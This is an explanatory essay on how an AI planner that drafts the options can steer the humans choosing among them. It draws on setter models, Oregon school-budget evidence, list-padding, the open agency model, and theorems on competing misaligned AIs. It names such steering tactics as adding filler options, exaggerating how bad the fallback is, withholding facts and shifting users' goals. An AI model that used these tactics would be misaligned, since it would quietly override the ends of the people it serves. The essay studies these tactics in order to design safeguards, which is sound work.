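# Competing AI proposers, critics and human-written alternatives: safeguards for human ends when AI draws up the options

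## How the writer of a list can steer the person who chooses from it

Agenda control is the influence someone has over a decision by choosing which options the decision-maker sees. Political scientists and economists have studied it since the 1970s, mainly in legislatures and referendums, where a committee or an official drafts a measure and other people vote on it. AI systems now do some of the same drafting. Someone who asks a language model for three ways to cut a budget and then picks one still makes the final choice, but only from the options the model listed.

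Suppose a town's riverside district floods every few years. The council asks an AI planner what to do, and the planner returns three plans: a concrete wall along the whole bank for 39 million dollars, the same wall with a pumping station for 58 million, and a buyout that clears all 300 homes. The council debates for a month and votes for the plain wall. Nobody has overruled the council, but it never considered paying farmers upstream to let their fields flood, or raising the houses street by street, because neither idea was on the list.

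The planner is the proposer, the person or AI system that puts options forward. The council is the chooser, the person or body that picks one. The townspeople's ends are what they ultimately want from the decision, which is to stay dry, keep their neighbours and go on affording the taxes. A wall is only a plan, and it is worth having so far as it serves those ends. Much of the theory depends on the fallback, which is what happens if the chooser rejects every option on the list. For the town, that means more winters behind the old embankment.

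A list can go wrong in several ways, and each needs a different repair. An option can be missing, as the upstream fields are here. An option can also be misdescribed, as the wall would be if its price left out forty years of maintenance. If the planner prints the wall first, in a box marked "recommended", it steers the council's attention without hiding or misstating anything.

A planner can do all of this without being hostile. The classic proposer in the literature is a school superintendent who asks for a large budget and may sincerely believe that the schools need it.

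### An offer the chooser can only take or leave

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) gives the standard answer to how far a proposer can push. In its model, only one official, the "agenda setter", may put a spending proposal to the voters, who accept or reject it. If they reject it, a fallback takes effect that the law has fixed in advance and the setter cannot change. The setter knows what the voters want and would like to spend as much as possible.

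A number line with a single chooser shows the mechanism. Each unit on the line represents 20 million dollars of flood works. The council's ideal is 1, or 20 million dollars, and the fallback is 0, no works at all. Suppose the council dislikes a plan that is too big exactly as much as one that is too small by the same amount, as *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2020) also assumes. The fallback misses the ideal by one unit, so the council will accept any plan that misses by less than that, meaning anything between 0 and 2. A planner that favours big works can therefore offer 1.95, the 39-million-dollar wall, and the council will accept it, though it spends nearly twice what it wanted and ends up barely happier than if it had done nothing.

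Suppose the fallback is worse because an inspector has condemned the old embankment. If the council approves nothing, the embankment comes down and the district is left at −1, less protected than today. That is two units from the ideal, so the council now prefers every plan below 3 to the fallback, and the 58-million-dollar version (2.9 on the scale) would pass if the planner offered it alone. The council's wishes are the same in both cases. In general, with an ideal at v and a fallback at q below it, the ceiling is 2v − q, so it rises by one unit for each unit the fallback worsens. A proposer whose favourite plan lies under the ceiling proposes that plan.

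The formula also works in the chooser's favour. If the council first secures a 12-million-dollar repair that will go ahead regardless, the fallback moves to 0.6 and the ceiling drops to 1.4, or 28 million dollars. If the fallback is already the council's ideal, no proposal for bigger works can pass.

Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to demolish a bridge and build a new one. If voters can only accept or reject the department's proposal, then the worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a replacement they will approve. If it is bad enough, they will approve a bridge that every one of them would prefer to be smaller. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis, by contrast, implies that if a new bridge is worth building at all, its best size doesn't depend on the state of the old one. The same reasoning led Romer and Rosenthal to doubt zero-base budgeting, which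 makes agencies justify their whole budget from nothing every few years. Its backers meant it to restrain agencies, but it might well strengthen the agency that writes the proposal, because a fallback of zero is frightening for any service that people need.

They do acknowledge that controlled agendas have a benefit, since a single proposer gets a decision made with little effort in situations where open majority voting can cycle through the options without settling on one. AI planners offer the same benefit, which is much of the reason people use them.

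### Evidence from school budgets

Oregon's school districts nearly matched the model. State law let each district spend a base amount without a referendum. This amount was calculated from the district's 1916 spending, increased by 6 per cent a year. The base was comfortable in some districts but zero in many others. To spend more, a district had to win a referendum, and if it lost every one it held, it could spend only the base amount.

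Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, analysed 111 of these districts that held budget votes in 1971. They estimated that a district needed about 211 dollars per student to keep its schools open. Proposals were 14.3 per cent higher where the fallback was just below that amount, so that a "no" threatened to shut the schools, than where it was just above. The figure is rough (the standard error would allow anything from about 4 to 25 per cent), but the direction matches the theory. The threat was credible, since some Oregon districts did close their schools for several months after failed votes.

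The study also found that voters acted almost exactly as if Oregon's grants to their districts did not exist, which the 1978 model had not accounted for. An extra dollar from the state became an extra dollar of school spending, with no relief for local taxpayers. Voters' ignorance of the grants also made the fallback look worse than it was. The average grant was 229 dollars per student, enough to clear the 211-dollar line, so in nearly every district a well-informed voter could have voted "no" without expecting the schools to shut. In a setter model, a fallback that the chooser wrongly believes to be terrible is as useful to the proposer as one that is terrible. In the flooded town, the planner's paragraph on what happens if the council does nothing therefore deserves as much checking as the plans.

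Other parts of the Oregon data fit the simplest model badly. If setters knew the voters as well as it assumes, every budget would narrowly pass on the first vote. Only 69 of the 111 passed on the first vote, while another 25 passed on the second, 13 on the third and four on the fourth. Superintendents who lost seldom cut their budgets by much. Of the 42 who failed the first time, 16 proposed the same budget again and three raised it. The "almost 2" of the number line is best read as an upper limit, because real proposers have to guess what people will accept and sometimes ask for too much or too little.

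A later reform was closer to an experiment because it changed the fallback itself. From 1987 through 1990, an Oregon "safety net" guaranteed each district at least its previous year's spending in dollars, whatever the voters decided. In *The twilight of the setter?*, Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal find that this sharply limited the setter's ability to threaten voters with the fallback.

Not every proposer with agenda control uses it. *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions* (1992), a study of 544 New York school districts, found that large districts behaved more like budget-maximizers, while small ones proposed something close to what the median voter wanted. Proposers and voters may also disagree about what to build rather than how much to spend. Biasi, Lafortune and Schönholzer (2025), in *How Political Institutions Shape Education Spending*, fitted a setter model to 7,511 votes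 on school building bonds in eight American states and estimated that voters prefer more classroom space, whereas districts prefer upgrades such as athletic facilities. This is closer to the flood case, where the planner and the town may disagree about what to build.

All these studies concern human officials facing an electorate, and the model behind them is a severe simplification. Rosenthal (2012), in *The Setter Model*, grants that it puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on the political process. The model cannot predict how far a given AI planner will push, but it is useful for identifying two things to examine, the fallback and the proposer's monopoly. Oregon's voters could guess which way a superintendent leaned, whereas the council may have no idea which way its AI planner leans, if it leans at all.

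### Why asking for more plans, or asking again, helps less than it seems

The town got three plans rather than a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. *On the rule of k names* (Barberà and Coelho, 2004) studies a family of procedures that bear on whether a longer list from the same proposer would limit the proposer's influence. In these procedures, a committee puts k names on a list, and one outside person appoints somebody from it. Catholic dioceses have chosen bishops this way, Brazil's federal universities choose their rectors from lists of three, and in Mexico the president sends the Senate three names for a seat on the Supreme Court.

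Their simplest case has one proposer, one chooser and four candidates. The proposer ranks them a, b, c, d, and the chooser ranks them c, b, a, d. With a list of one, the proposer names a and gets a. With a list of two, it names a and d, and the chooser, who ranks d last, still appoints a. With a list of three, the proposer can no longer get a, because any three names must include b or c, and the chooser prefers both to a. It therefore offers a, b and d, and the chooser takes b. The chooser gets c, her favourite, only when all four names are on the list.

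In general, a candidate wins from a list of k names only if the chooser likes the other k − 1 less. The proposer can arrange this for any candidate except the chooser's k − 1 least favourite. If there are m known candidates, the proposer can therefore get its favourite among the chooser's top m − k + 1. With ten candidates and a list of three, that is the top eight, so the list spares the chooser only her two worst outcomes. To hold the proposer to her top three, she would have to insist on a list of eight.

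In Barberà and Coelho's equivalent description, the chooser in effect strikes out k − 1 candidates and the proposer appoints from the rest. They also point out that candidate d changes the outcome even though nobody would ever appoint d. Without d in the pool, a two-name list would have produced b. Adding hopeless candidates, or near-copies of existing ones, is therefore an obvious way to manipulate the rule.

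This weakness is worse with an AI planner, because there is no fixed pool of plans. The planner can write a tenth or a hundredth plan with almost no effort, including plans that no council would accept. The number m then has no limit, m − k + 1 grows with it, and the length of the list no longer constrains the proposer. The flood list may be an example. For a council that wants to spend 20 million dollars, the 58-million-dollar wall and the clearance of 300 homes are both fillers that make the 39-million-dollar wall look moderate. The fallback still constrains the planner, because the council can reject all three plans, so the limit is again the ceiling of the setter model.

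If the chooser can credibly threaten to pick d whenever the proposer pads the list with it, the proposer does better to offer only a and b, and she gets b. Barberà and Coelho take such threats seriously because proposers and choosers often deal with each other repeatedly. A town that consults the same planner every year could have a policy of refusing any list with obvious padding, but it would have to recognize padding and be willing to follow through.

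Evidence on whether people behave in these procedures as the theory assumes is limited but encouraging. In *On the Selection of Arbitrators*, de Clippel, Eliaz and Knight tested ways for two parties in a dispute to choose an arbitrator, including a sequential procedure called shortlisting. Their experimental results were consistent with the theoretical predictions.

Proposers sometimes choose to offer a wide choice. Kartik and colleagues ask what a proposer should do when it does not know the chooser's ideal and fears a rejection. Under reasonable conditions, it does best by letting her choose anything between the fallback and its own favourite, and she then often gets exactly what she wants. The proposer offers this range because it does not know her ideal. Once it does, the model reduces to Romer and Rosenthal's. The proposer also gives less room to a chooser it expects to be agreeable.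 A planner that has read ten years of council minutes can probably guess fairly well the most the council will accept, so better prediction of what people will accept may leave the chooser worse off.

The council could also vote a plan down and ask for another, but this can backfire for a body that decides by majority. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) model an agenda setter who makes a series of proposals before a deadline, each put to a vote against the policy left in place by the previous vote. Even though the voters look ahead and the setter cannot commit to later proposals, she gets her favourite outcome from any starting policy if there are enough rounds and if, for every policy other than her favourite, there is an alternative that both she and a majority prefer.

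*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022), an earlier version of the paper, gives a small example. The setter ranks four policies W, X, Y and Z, from best to worst, and Z is in force. Two of the three voters prefer Y to Z, two prefer X to Y, and two prefer W to X, with a different pair each time. All three prefer Z to W. With three rounds left, the setter proposes Y. The voters can see that the remaining rounds will end at W if they accept and at X if they refuse. Two of them prefer W to X, so Y passes. The group ends up with W, which all three voters like less than Z, without ever voting between the two.

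This trap needs a group in which different majorities want different things, so it does not threaten a single chooser with settled preferences. That condition also tends to fail when the question has only one or two dimensions, such as how high to build a wall, but in the standard model it nearly always holds with three or more. A flood plan can easily have that many: height, cost, who has to move and who pays. The deadline matters too. Ali and colleagues cite models without one, in which the constant chance to reopen the question severely limits the setter. They infer that a clever setter would invent excuses for a deadline.

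### The open agency model

If the problem is that one proposer controls the list, the natural response is to use several. Eric Drexler, at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed a version of this in 2023, called the open agency model. He offered it as an alternative to the idea of a single powerful AI agent that makes and carries out its own plans. In an open agency, people supply the goal as a prompt, and a range of different generative models each draft plans. Other models, also of different kinds, compare and criticise the plans, and people choose among them. Task-specific systems then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, under budgets and deadlines, while independent monitors report on the results so that people can revise the plan along the way. The follow-up article *Role Architectures* calls choice "a human function", which AI supports with evaluation and explanation.

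In the flooded town, several models would draft plans, a second set of models would critique the cost estimates, and the council would vote. The town would perhaps try out one stretch of wall or one flooded field before committing the full sum. This scheme addresses the lack of rival proposals, which Romer and Rosenthal blamed. They left open whether competition for the proposer's position would bring outcomes back to what the median voter wants, and later theorists have found conditions under which rivalry gives the chooser guarantees.

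Drexler specifies that the model describes roles, not the systems that fill them. One very capable AI model could in principle play every part, and *Role Architectures* notes that similar roles may need only different prompts. This keeps costs down, but a council's five proposers and four critics could then all be the same AI model, with the same blind spots.

The harder objection is that reading a plan may not show people why it is on the list. Drexler contrasts the hidden plans of a unitary agent with those of an open agency, which he calls externalized and interpretable. A footnote adds that humans can interpret them only "with caveats", and that a poorly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection. This deals with plans that are vague or skip a step, but a clear, accurate and complete plan can still be on the list for a bad reason. An engineer might check every line of the wall plan,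 from the height to the price of the concrete, and find no fault, but she still wouldn't learn why the planner offered a wall and left out the upstream fields. The plan would read the same whether the planner never generated the idea of using the fields, costed it and found it hopeless, or was trained largely on data from firms that build walls.

Drexler would presumably reply that, with enough different proposers, nobody needs to know. If one model is biased towards walls, another will suggest the fields, and the council can compare the two. That is a good reply if the models' biases differ, which is an empirical question. Drexler's case also relies on language models having no goals of their own, so that a proposal is just one output among many. But *Role Architectures* says in a note that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers people rate highly,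 could create strong and possibly perverse preferences.

Choosing from a list also conveys only a limited amount of information. Picking one of three plans conveys at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, of information about what the town wants, and picking one of a thousand conveys at most about ten bits. A flood plan settles hundreds of details, from the route of the wall to whose garden it crosses, and the council's vote conveys almost nothing about what the town wants for most of them. Whoever wrote the plan decides those details. The council can gain some control over them by sending plans back with comments and by writing plans of its own.

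### Five remedies

Two of the remedies add options that would otherwise be missing from the list. The council can consult several independently trained proposers, hoping they overlook different things. Or it can require human-written alternatives alongside the AI's options, perhaps from the county's river engineer, who might well know about the upstream fields. Either remedy also ends the take-it-or-leave-it offer, because the planner no longer decides alone what its wall is compared with. The right to amend the planner's text would give the council further influence.

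Disclosure can also help with missing options. A filter record shows which options the planner generated but dropped before the chooser saw the list, and why. The council might learn from it that the planner dropped the fields because it assumed the farmers would refuse, which the council could check with a few telephone calls. The record will not include options that the planner never generated.

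The remedy for misdescribed options is adversarial criticism, in which a person or AI system looks for faults in an option someone else proposed, such as the forty years of maintenance missing from the price of the wall. Given the Oregon evidence, the critic should also check how the fallback is described. Criticizing the listed plans helps less when the fault lies in what the list omits.

The remaining remedy, for steered attention, is to withhold rankings, recommendations and defaults. A default is the option that takes effect if the chooser does nothing, such as a wall contract that the town clerk will sign on 1 March unless the council objects. Without the "recommended" box or the March date, the council has to compare the three plans on their merits, but two are still walls and the third still clears the district.

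## Why competition between proposers should help, in theory

A council with only one planner can announce a minimum standard before the planner starts work and promise to reject any plan below it, even one that would improve on the fallback of doing nothing. In *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018) work out how much such a promise helps, which gives a baseline for judging what a second or third planner adds.

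### One proposer and a bar set in advance

In Kleinberg and Kleinberg's model, the proposer draws n plans at random from a pool and shows the chooser only one. Each plan has one value to her and another to the proposer, and both get zero if she rejects it. The benchmark is the average value she would get if she could inspect all n plans and take her favourite. The Kleinbergs prove that she can always secure at least half of this by accepting only plans worth at least a certain amount to her, however badly the proposer's interests clash with hers.

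The bar that works, θ, is the median value of the best of the n plans, so the best plan is as likely to miss it as to clear it. Half the time, at least one plan clears the bar, and the proposer submits one that does because it gains nothing from a rejection, so the chooser gets at least θ. She also gets part of the surplus, the amount by which a plan's value exceeds θ. If a plan clears the bar, there is at least an even chance that no other plan does, in which case the proposer has to submit that plan and she gets its full surplus. Her average is therefore at least half of θ plus half of the total expected surplus across all plans. The best plan is never worth more than θ plus the total surplus, so on average she gets at least half of its expected value.

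Suppose the planner searches ten plans whose values to the council are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of the ten is worth 0.91 on average, and the median bar is 0.93. A planner with exactly the opposite tastes would submit the worst plan that clears the bar, and the council would average about 0.48. Most of the loss comes from the half of searches in which no plan clears the bar. The median bar suits a chooser who wants a guarantee that holds for every pool of plans, but a bar of 0.75 does much better in this case, because some plan clears it 94 per cent of the time and the council averages at least 0.7 across all searches.

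For some pools, half is the most she can get. The usual example comes from prophet inequalities, the mathematics of when to stop searching through a series of offers, which Kleinberg and Kleinberg use in their proof. Suppose the planner always has an ordinary plan worth 1 to the council, and one time in 100 it also finds a plan worth 100, but it prefers the ordinary one. The council would average 1.99 if it could search for itself. It gets 1 if it accepts the ordinary plan, and it also averages 1 if it holds out for the rare one.

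To set the bar, the chooser must know n and how her own values are distributed over the pool. She must also be able to value the plan in front of her. She doesn't need to know what the proposer wants, and Kleinberg and Kleinberg conclude that knowing how hard the proposer searched matters more than knowing how much it likes the result. When the two sides' values are independent, a simple bar can secure 63 per cent of the benchmark. That share rises to nearly 75 per cent for large n if she can also see what each plan is worth to the proposer and sets a higher bar for the plans it likes best.

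With an AI planner, n is hard to find out. If a council sets the median bar for a thousand plans but the planner looked at only ten, the council will reject everything more than 99 per cent of the time. The distribution is no easier to find out, because a council that knew how good flood plans can get, and how often, would already have done much of the planning. Questioning the same planner more elaborately does not help either. Kleinberg and Kleinberg show that a single proposal and a suitable acceptance rule can reproduce the result of any other procedure with that proposer, including a request for a long list.

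### Several proposers, each of whom can lose

*Delegating to Multiple Agents* (Hajiaghayi, Rezaei and Shin, 2023) shows that competition can replace most of this knowledge. In its model, each proposer submits one plan from its own set, and the chooser takes the submission she likes best. The winner gets the value it places on its plan, and the losers get nothing.

Suppose first that the proposers know each other's plans. Three planners' best plans are worth 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 to the council, but each planner also has plans that it likes more and the council likes less. The council is sure to get at least 0.8, the value of the second-best planner's best plan. If the winning plan were worth less than that, say 0.6, at least one of the top two planners would be losing and getting nothing when it could win by submitting its best plan, so it would change its submission. The top planner has no reason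 to offer its 0.9 plan, because nobody can beat it once it offers 0.8 or slightly more. As in an auction, the winner only has to outbid the runner-up. The third planner makes no difference unless one of the others drops out, in which case the guarantee falls to 0.5.

The gap is small when the planners are evenly matched. If five planners each have ten plans, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the council gets a plan worth at least 0.956 on average, compared with 0.980 if it could see all fifty plans. The council doesn't need to set a bar or know anything about the pool to get this result.

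Competition guarantees the council only as much value as the second-best proposer can offer. If the proposers' best options are worth 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, the council is sure of only 0.1, and Hajiaghayi and colleagues prove that the loss can approach the whole range of possible values. A chooser who knows the distributions can still set a bar and get half, but with one dominant proposer she can't be sure of more than that. A council that consults one leading AI model and two much weaker ones is close to this position, since the leading model only has to beat what the weaker ones can produce.

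A worse failure is possible when proposers don't know each other's plans. Suppose each of five planners has a good plan, worth 0.9 to the council and 1 to itself, and a bad plan, worth about 0.1 to the council and 100 to itself. If the other four submit their bad plans, a planner that submits its good one is certain to get 1, while a planner that submits its bad one has about a one-in-five chance of getting 100. So all five submit their bad plans, and none gains by switching. If a planner knew that a rival's bad plan was slightly better for the council than its own, it would submit its good plan instead. That plan would beat the remaining bad ones, so the other planners would switch too.

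Hajiaghayi and colleagues prove that such equilibria can exist even among evenly matched proposers, if plans that are good for the chooser are bad enough for the proposers. Every proposer then submits its worst plan for the chooser. With five proposers and evenly spread values, their formula puts the average loss at 0.55 or more when each has ten plans, and at 0.89 or more when each has a hundred. The loss grows because the worst plan in a larger batch is worse, and AI planners can produce very large batches. The outlook is better when the proposers' tastes are unrelated to the chooser's rather than opposed to them. Each proposer could then submit the plan she would like best, but even with many proposers, each might gain up to about 0.39, on a scale from 0 to 1, by submitting a different plan.

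The council can reduce this danger by publishing the leading plan and letting the other planners submit counterproposals until no more come in. Each losing planner can then see the plan it has to beat, so the council no longer depends on planners guessing what plans their rivals have. However, the council has more plans to read, and planners may find it easier to collude when they can see each other's bids.

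### When the proposers supply advice

Often the council knows its options but lacks the facts it needs to choose between them, such as which stretches of the bank will give way. A planner can then steer the council by choosing what to report. Economists study this as Bayesian persuasion, in which an adviser commits in advance to a rule for what it will report, and the chooser, who knows the rule, acts on the report. In *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, Yachbes and Tardos (2026) apply this model to a single misaligned AI.

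Suppose the bank has 100 stretches, each with an independent 30 per cent chance of needing a wall. The council knows only these odds. The planner can inspect every stretch and wants as many walls as possible. Without advice, the council builds nothing, which is the right decision for 70 stretches on average. The planner's best rule is to recommend a wall for the 30 or so stretches that need one and for 30 of the 70 that don't. A recommendation is then right half the time, which is just enough for the council to follow it. The council builds 60 walls, of which 30 are needed, and correctly leaves 40 stretches alone, so it makes the right decision for 70 stretches, the same number as without advice.

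Yachbes and Tardos prove that the user never gains from the adviser when the facts are independent, as they are here. When the facts are related, she can gain, but she never does more than 1.5 times as well as she would without the adviser.

Whether a second adviser helps depends on whether it shares the first one's bias. In 2001 the economists Vijay Krishna and John Morgan analysed a chooser who consults two fully informed experts in turn, neither of whom can prove anything or commit to honesty. Consulting the second expert never helps if both are biased in the same direction. An adviser that also wants more walls, for example, has little reason to correct the first one's inflated count. If the experts are biased in opposite directions, consulting the second always helps, and a round of rebuttal can bring out all the information.

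Matthew Gentzkow and Emir Kamenica's 2017 paper studies competing persuaders who can commit to a reporting rule. According to Yachbes and Tardos's summary, it gives conditions under which competition reveals at least as much as collusion would, in a model where persuaders can choose very detailed reports, including reports that depend on each other's. The intuition is that a persuader can add to what its rivals have disclosed but can't remove any of it. If two persuaders both disclose everything, neither can hide anything by changing its own report, so full disclosure is always one possible equilibrium. This is only weakly reassuring on its own, because two persuaders who would both rather say little may also both stay silent.

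### When a mix of biased AIs comes close to the user's goals

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, a paper they first posted in 2025, ask when a user who can consult several misaligned AIs does about as well as if she had a perfectly aligned one. Their answer doesn't require any single AI to be close to her goals. It requires some weighted average of the AIs' goals to be close, which is the convex hull condition. (The convex hull of a set of points consists of every point you can reach by averaging them.)

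Write u(a, y) for the value to the user, between 0 and 1, of taking action a when the state of the world is y. Write Uᵢ(a, y) for the value of the same outcome to AI number i, or to the company behind it. The condition holds with error ε if there are weights w₁ to wₖ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that for every action and every state

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε.

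The constant is harmless, since adding the same amount to every outcome changes nobody's preferences.

Their main example is a doctor who consults medical AIs that drug companies have built or sponsored. Each AI shares the doctor's goal of helping patients, but its goal also includes a bonus when she prescribes its own company's drugs. Suppose there are three companies and the bonus is worth 0.3. Every drug has exactly one maker, so one of the three AIs gets the bonus whichever drug she chooses, and the average of their goals is always the doctor's own goal plus 0.1. The condition therefore holds exactly, even though every AI is badly biased.

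This depends on every treatment having a sponsor. If the doctor can also prescribe rest, which nobody sells, the average of the three goals favours any drug over rest by 0.1. The best choice of constant divides that gap evenly and leaves an error of 0.05. In the flooded town, builders profit from walls and manufacturers from pumps, but perhaps nobody makes money from letting the upstream fields flood.

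Collina and colleagues suggest another way to meet the condition. If every developer aims at the user's goals and errs at random, the errors cancel out as the number of AIs grows. By their formula, 355 AIs with independent errors are enough for three plans, ten possible states of the world, an error of at most 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence. Fewer may be enough in practice, but a council that consults five can't rely on this argument.

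### Why the user loses at most 2ε

Collina and colleagues prove several versions of their theorem. In the version with the fewest assumptions, each company first fixes how its AI will behave, as it does when it trains and releases a model. The user then tries all the AIs, picks the one that serves her best and acts on what that AI alone tells her. Each company cares about what she does, even if she picks another company's AI. In an equilibrium, no company would gain by changing its own AI while the others stayed the same.

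Let V be the average value that the user would get from a perfectly aligned AI with the same information, and E what she gets in equilibrium. Suppose that E is less than V − 2ε. Any company could make its AI behave exactly like the aligned one. The user would switch to that AI and get V, and the outcome would be the same whichever company made the change. But in equilibrium no company wants to make it, so every company must like the present outcome at least as much as the aligned one. The present outcome must therefore score at least as high as the aligned one on any weighted average of the companies' goals, including the average that tracks the user's own goals. That average is within ε of her values, apart from the constant, which cancels. So V − ε is at most E + ε, and E is at least V − 2ε, which contradicts the supposition.

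When a weighted average of the companies' goals matches the user's, the companies can't all prefer an outcome that is bad for her, and any company that doesn't prefer it can overturn it. If an aligned AI would give her a utility of 0.8 and the error in the match is 0.05, she gets at least 0.7 in every equilibrium. Neither she nor the companies need to know the weights.

The same 2ε bound holds when she talks to all the AIs and combines their answers, provided that an aligned AI could have led her to the best action given everything that she and the AIs know. A further version covers a user who reports her beliefs honestly but only usually picks the action that looks best to her. It adds error terms to the bound and assumes that her information largely overlaps with the AIs'.

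Different biases protect the user only if the AIs respond to each other. Collina and colleagues show this with a judge who hears from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. The prosecutor likes convictions, especially of the guilty, and the lawyer likes acquittals, especially of the innocent. Their goals add up exactly to the judge's. The judge knows that eight of every twelve defendants are guilty. If each side ignores the other, the prosecutor says nothing, because a judge who knows only the odds will convict everyone. The lawyer vouches for the four innocent defendants and four of the guilty ones. Each of those eight is then as likely to be innocent as guilty, and the judge, who acquits when the odds are even, lets them all go. She gets eight verdicts right, as many as if she had heard from nobody. Once the prosecutor takes the lawyer into account, he gains by exposing the four guilty defendants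 the lawyer vouched for, and the judge gets all twelve verdicts right.

A council that asks five chatbots the same question may be like the judge whose advisers ignore each other. The chatbots won't correct each other's omissions unless they or their makers stand to gain from it.

Collina and colleagues also computed equilibria for small simulated markets with up to six AIs. Even in her worst equilibrium, the user always did at least as well as the theoretical bound, though sometimes only just. In most of the markets, adding a second AI made a significant difference. They acknowledge that the model requires a lot of everyone, because equilibria are hard to compute even in simpler games and the user has to draw the correct conclusions from whatever the AIs tell her.

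### Testing whether a good mix exists

Collina and colleagues also tested whether a mix of AIs can come closer to a user's values than any single one. One test used 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini scored each scenario from 0 to 100 under a prompt that told it to judge like an ordinary person with common sense, and these scores stood in for the user's values. The larger GPT-4.1 then rephrased the prompt in 100 ways, and GPT-4.1-mini scored the scenarios again under each version, which gave 100 slightly different AIs. The other test used film ratings from MovieLens and 100 variants of a film-rating prompt. This time, the average rating that real people had given each film represented the user's values.

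They compared the best single AI, the simple average of all the AIs and the best weighted mix, fitting the weights on part of the data and checking them on the rest. With all 100 AIs available, the mix's squared error on ETHICS was about 52 per cent lower than the best single AI's. On MovieLens it was about 71 per cent lower when the weights had to add up to 1 and 75 per cent lower when they didn't. The mixes without that restriction used only about 18 of the AIs for ETHICS and 26 for MovieLens. Simple averaging did poorly, and on MovieLens it was worse than the best single AI.

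The theorem requires only that a good mix exists, so the failure of simple averaging doesn't count against it. Random errors around the right answer would have cancelled in a simple average, so the variants probably shared some of their errors. A user also can't get the benefit just by averaging the answers herself, because the researchers needed her ratings for comparison to find the good weights.

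These tests support the condition only loosely. The theorem limits the error for every action in every state, but the tests measured average error, which can be small even when the error on an important decision is large. In the ETHICS test, the "user" and all the AIs were also the same model under different prompts. A third test avoids that problem by comparing the survey answers of real Americans with those of nine language models. The best mix of models was again consistently closer to a person's answers than the best single model.

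### One policy for every user

Most AIs serve many people who want different things. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, extend the theorem to this case and find that the protection it gives users depends on whether companies can treat them differently. If each company can set a separate policy for each user, as it might with a chatbot that remembers past conversations, a version of the convex hull condition again protects every user in every equilibrium. If each company must release one policy for everybody, as with a model that anyone can download, the same condition allows equilibria in which the AIs tell nobody anything useful.

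Their proof uses an example that can be retold with two towns on the same river. Each town wants to reinforce the one stretch of bank, out of 100, that is going to fail. Reinforcing the right stretch is worth 0.9 to a town, and a cheap all-purpose measure is worth 0.05. A blind guess is worth less than 0.01, so an uninformed town takes the cheap measure. Two planners both know which stretch will fail. The first planner gets 1/3 if the first town reinforces the right stretch and 2/3 if the second town takes the cheap measure. The second planner has the same payoffs with the towns swapped. If both planners stay silent, both towns take the cheap measure and each planner gets 2/3. If either planner speaks, both towns hear it and reinforce the right stretch, and that planner's score falls to 1/3. Both therefore stay silent, and each town gets 0.05 instead of 0.9.

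With separate policies, the first planner can tell only the first town where to build, and the second planner only the second. Each gains by doing so whatever the other does, so both towns learn where to build. The planners end up with 1/3 each, less than if both had kept quiet, so competition has forced them into an outcome neither wanted.

The example is contrived, and it shows only that silence can be an equilibrium. Collina and colleagues also give a condition that rules it out. If each company's goal is close to a weighted sum of the users' goals, every user has some company that gives her weight, and the AIs can reveal everything they know, then even a single policy protects everyone. This condition is harder to satisfy than the weaker one. In their tests on survey data from American demographic groups, its error was 30 to 40 per cent larger, and many individual models gave almost no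 weight to at least one group. The protection can also break down when one new user arrives whose preferences don't fit, but with separate policies the original users keep their guarantee.

A lone planner can use what it knows about the council to the council's disadvantage, as in Kartik and colleagues' model. If planners compete, they can use the same knowledge to make the council a better offer.

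### What the chooser has to be able to do

All of these guarantees assume that the chooser can judge how well each option serves her own ends. In the contest between planners, she picks the plan that is worth most to her, but a real council picks the plan that looks best. If one planner honestly presents a plan worth 0.9 and another makes a plan worth 0.5 look like it is worth 0.95, the council picks the second and gets 0.5. Adding planners could make this worse, because each new one might make a bad plan look better than the good ones.

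The persuasion models instead assume that the user already knows every action open to her and understands each AI's habits well enough to discount what it says. Competition may then bring out the facts about the upstream fields, but only if the council has already thought of using those fields. The search models of Kleinberg and Kleinberg and of Hajiaghayi and colleagues do allow for plans the chooser could never have found herself.

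Her ends also have to stay fixed, because the proof of the 2ε bound uses the same function u before and after the conversation. If a planner persuaded the townspeople that they had always wanted a promenade on top of a wall, the wall would score well by their new ends. A rival could win them back only by changing their minds again, and the theorem doesn't determine whose version of their ends should count.

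The assumption that some mix of the AIs comes close to her goals fails when all of them share a bias. Suppose every planner values outcomes as the council does but adds 0.2 to any plan that involves construction. Every weighted average of their goals contains the same 0.2. The smallest possible error is 0.1, so the theorem allows a loss of 0.2. The council can suffer this kind of loss if, for example, the fields are worth 0.7 to the town and the wall 0.55, because each planner scores the wall at 0.75 and prefers it. None of them gains by revealing the survey that shows how much water the fields can hold, and a tenth planner with the same bias wouldn't either. This is Krishna and Morgan's result about advisers biased in the same direction, and how far it applies to AI planners depends on how similar separately trained models are.

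A shared bias also weakens the contest between proposers, which relies on the loser getting nothing. A planner that only aims to get walls built loses nothing when a rival's wall wins, so it has no reason to submit something better. Kleinberg and Kleinberg's bar still works, because it already assumes the worst about the proposer. A council that suspects all its planners share a bias can treat them as one planner with a larger batch, set the bar accordingly and still expect at least half the value of the best plan in that batch. But this guarantee covers only the plans in the batch, so it doesn't help if no planner came up with the fields.

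## Whether separately trained models are independent in practice

A second planner protects the council against the first one's oversights only if it overlooks different things. Suppose each of three planners leaves a good option, such as the upstream fields, off its list 30 per cent of the time. If their lapses are independent, all three leave it off in only 2.7 per cent of cases (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If instead 20 of those 30 percentage points have a common cause, perhaps because all three planners learned from engineering manuals that hardly mention flooding farmland on purpose, then all three miss the option about 20 per cent of the time. Adding more planners that learned from the same manuals wouldn't bring the figure below 20 per cent.

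The council could not tell which situation it is in by testing the planners one at a time, because each planner's miss rate is 30 per cent in both. It has to give all the planners the same problems and see whether they fail on the same ones.

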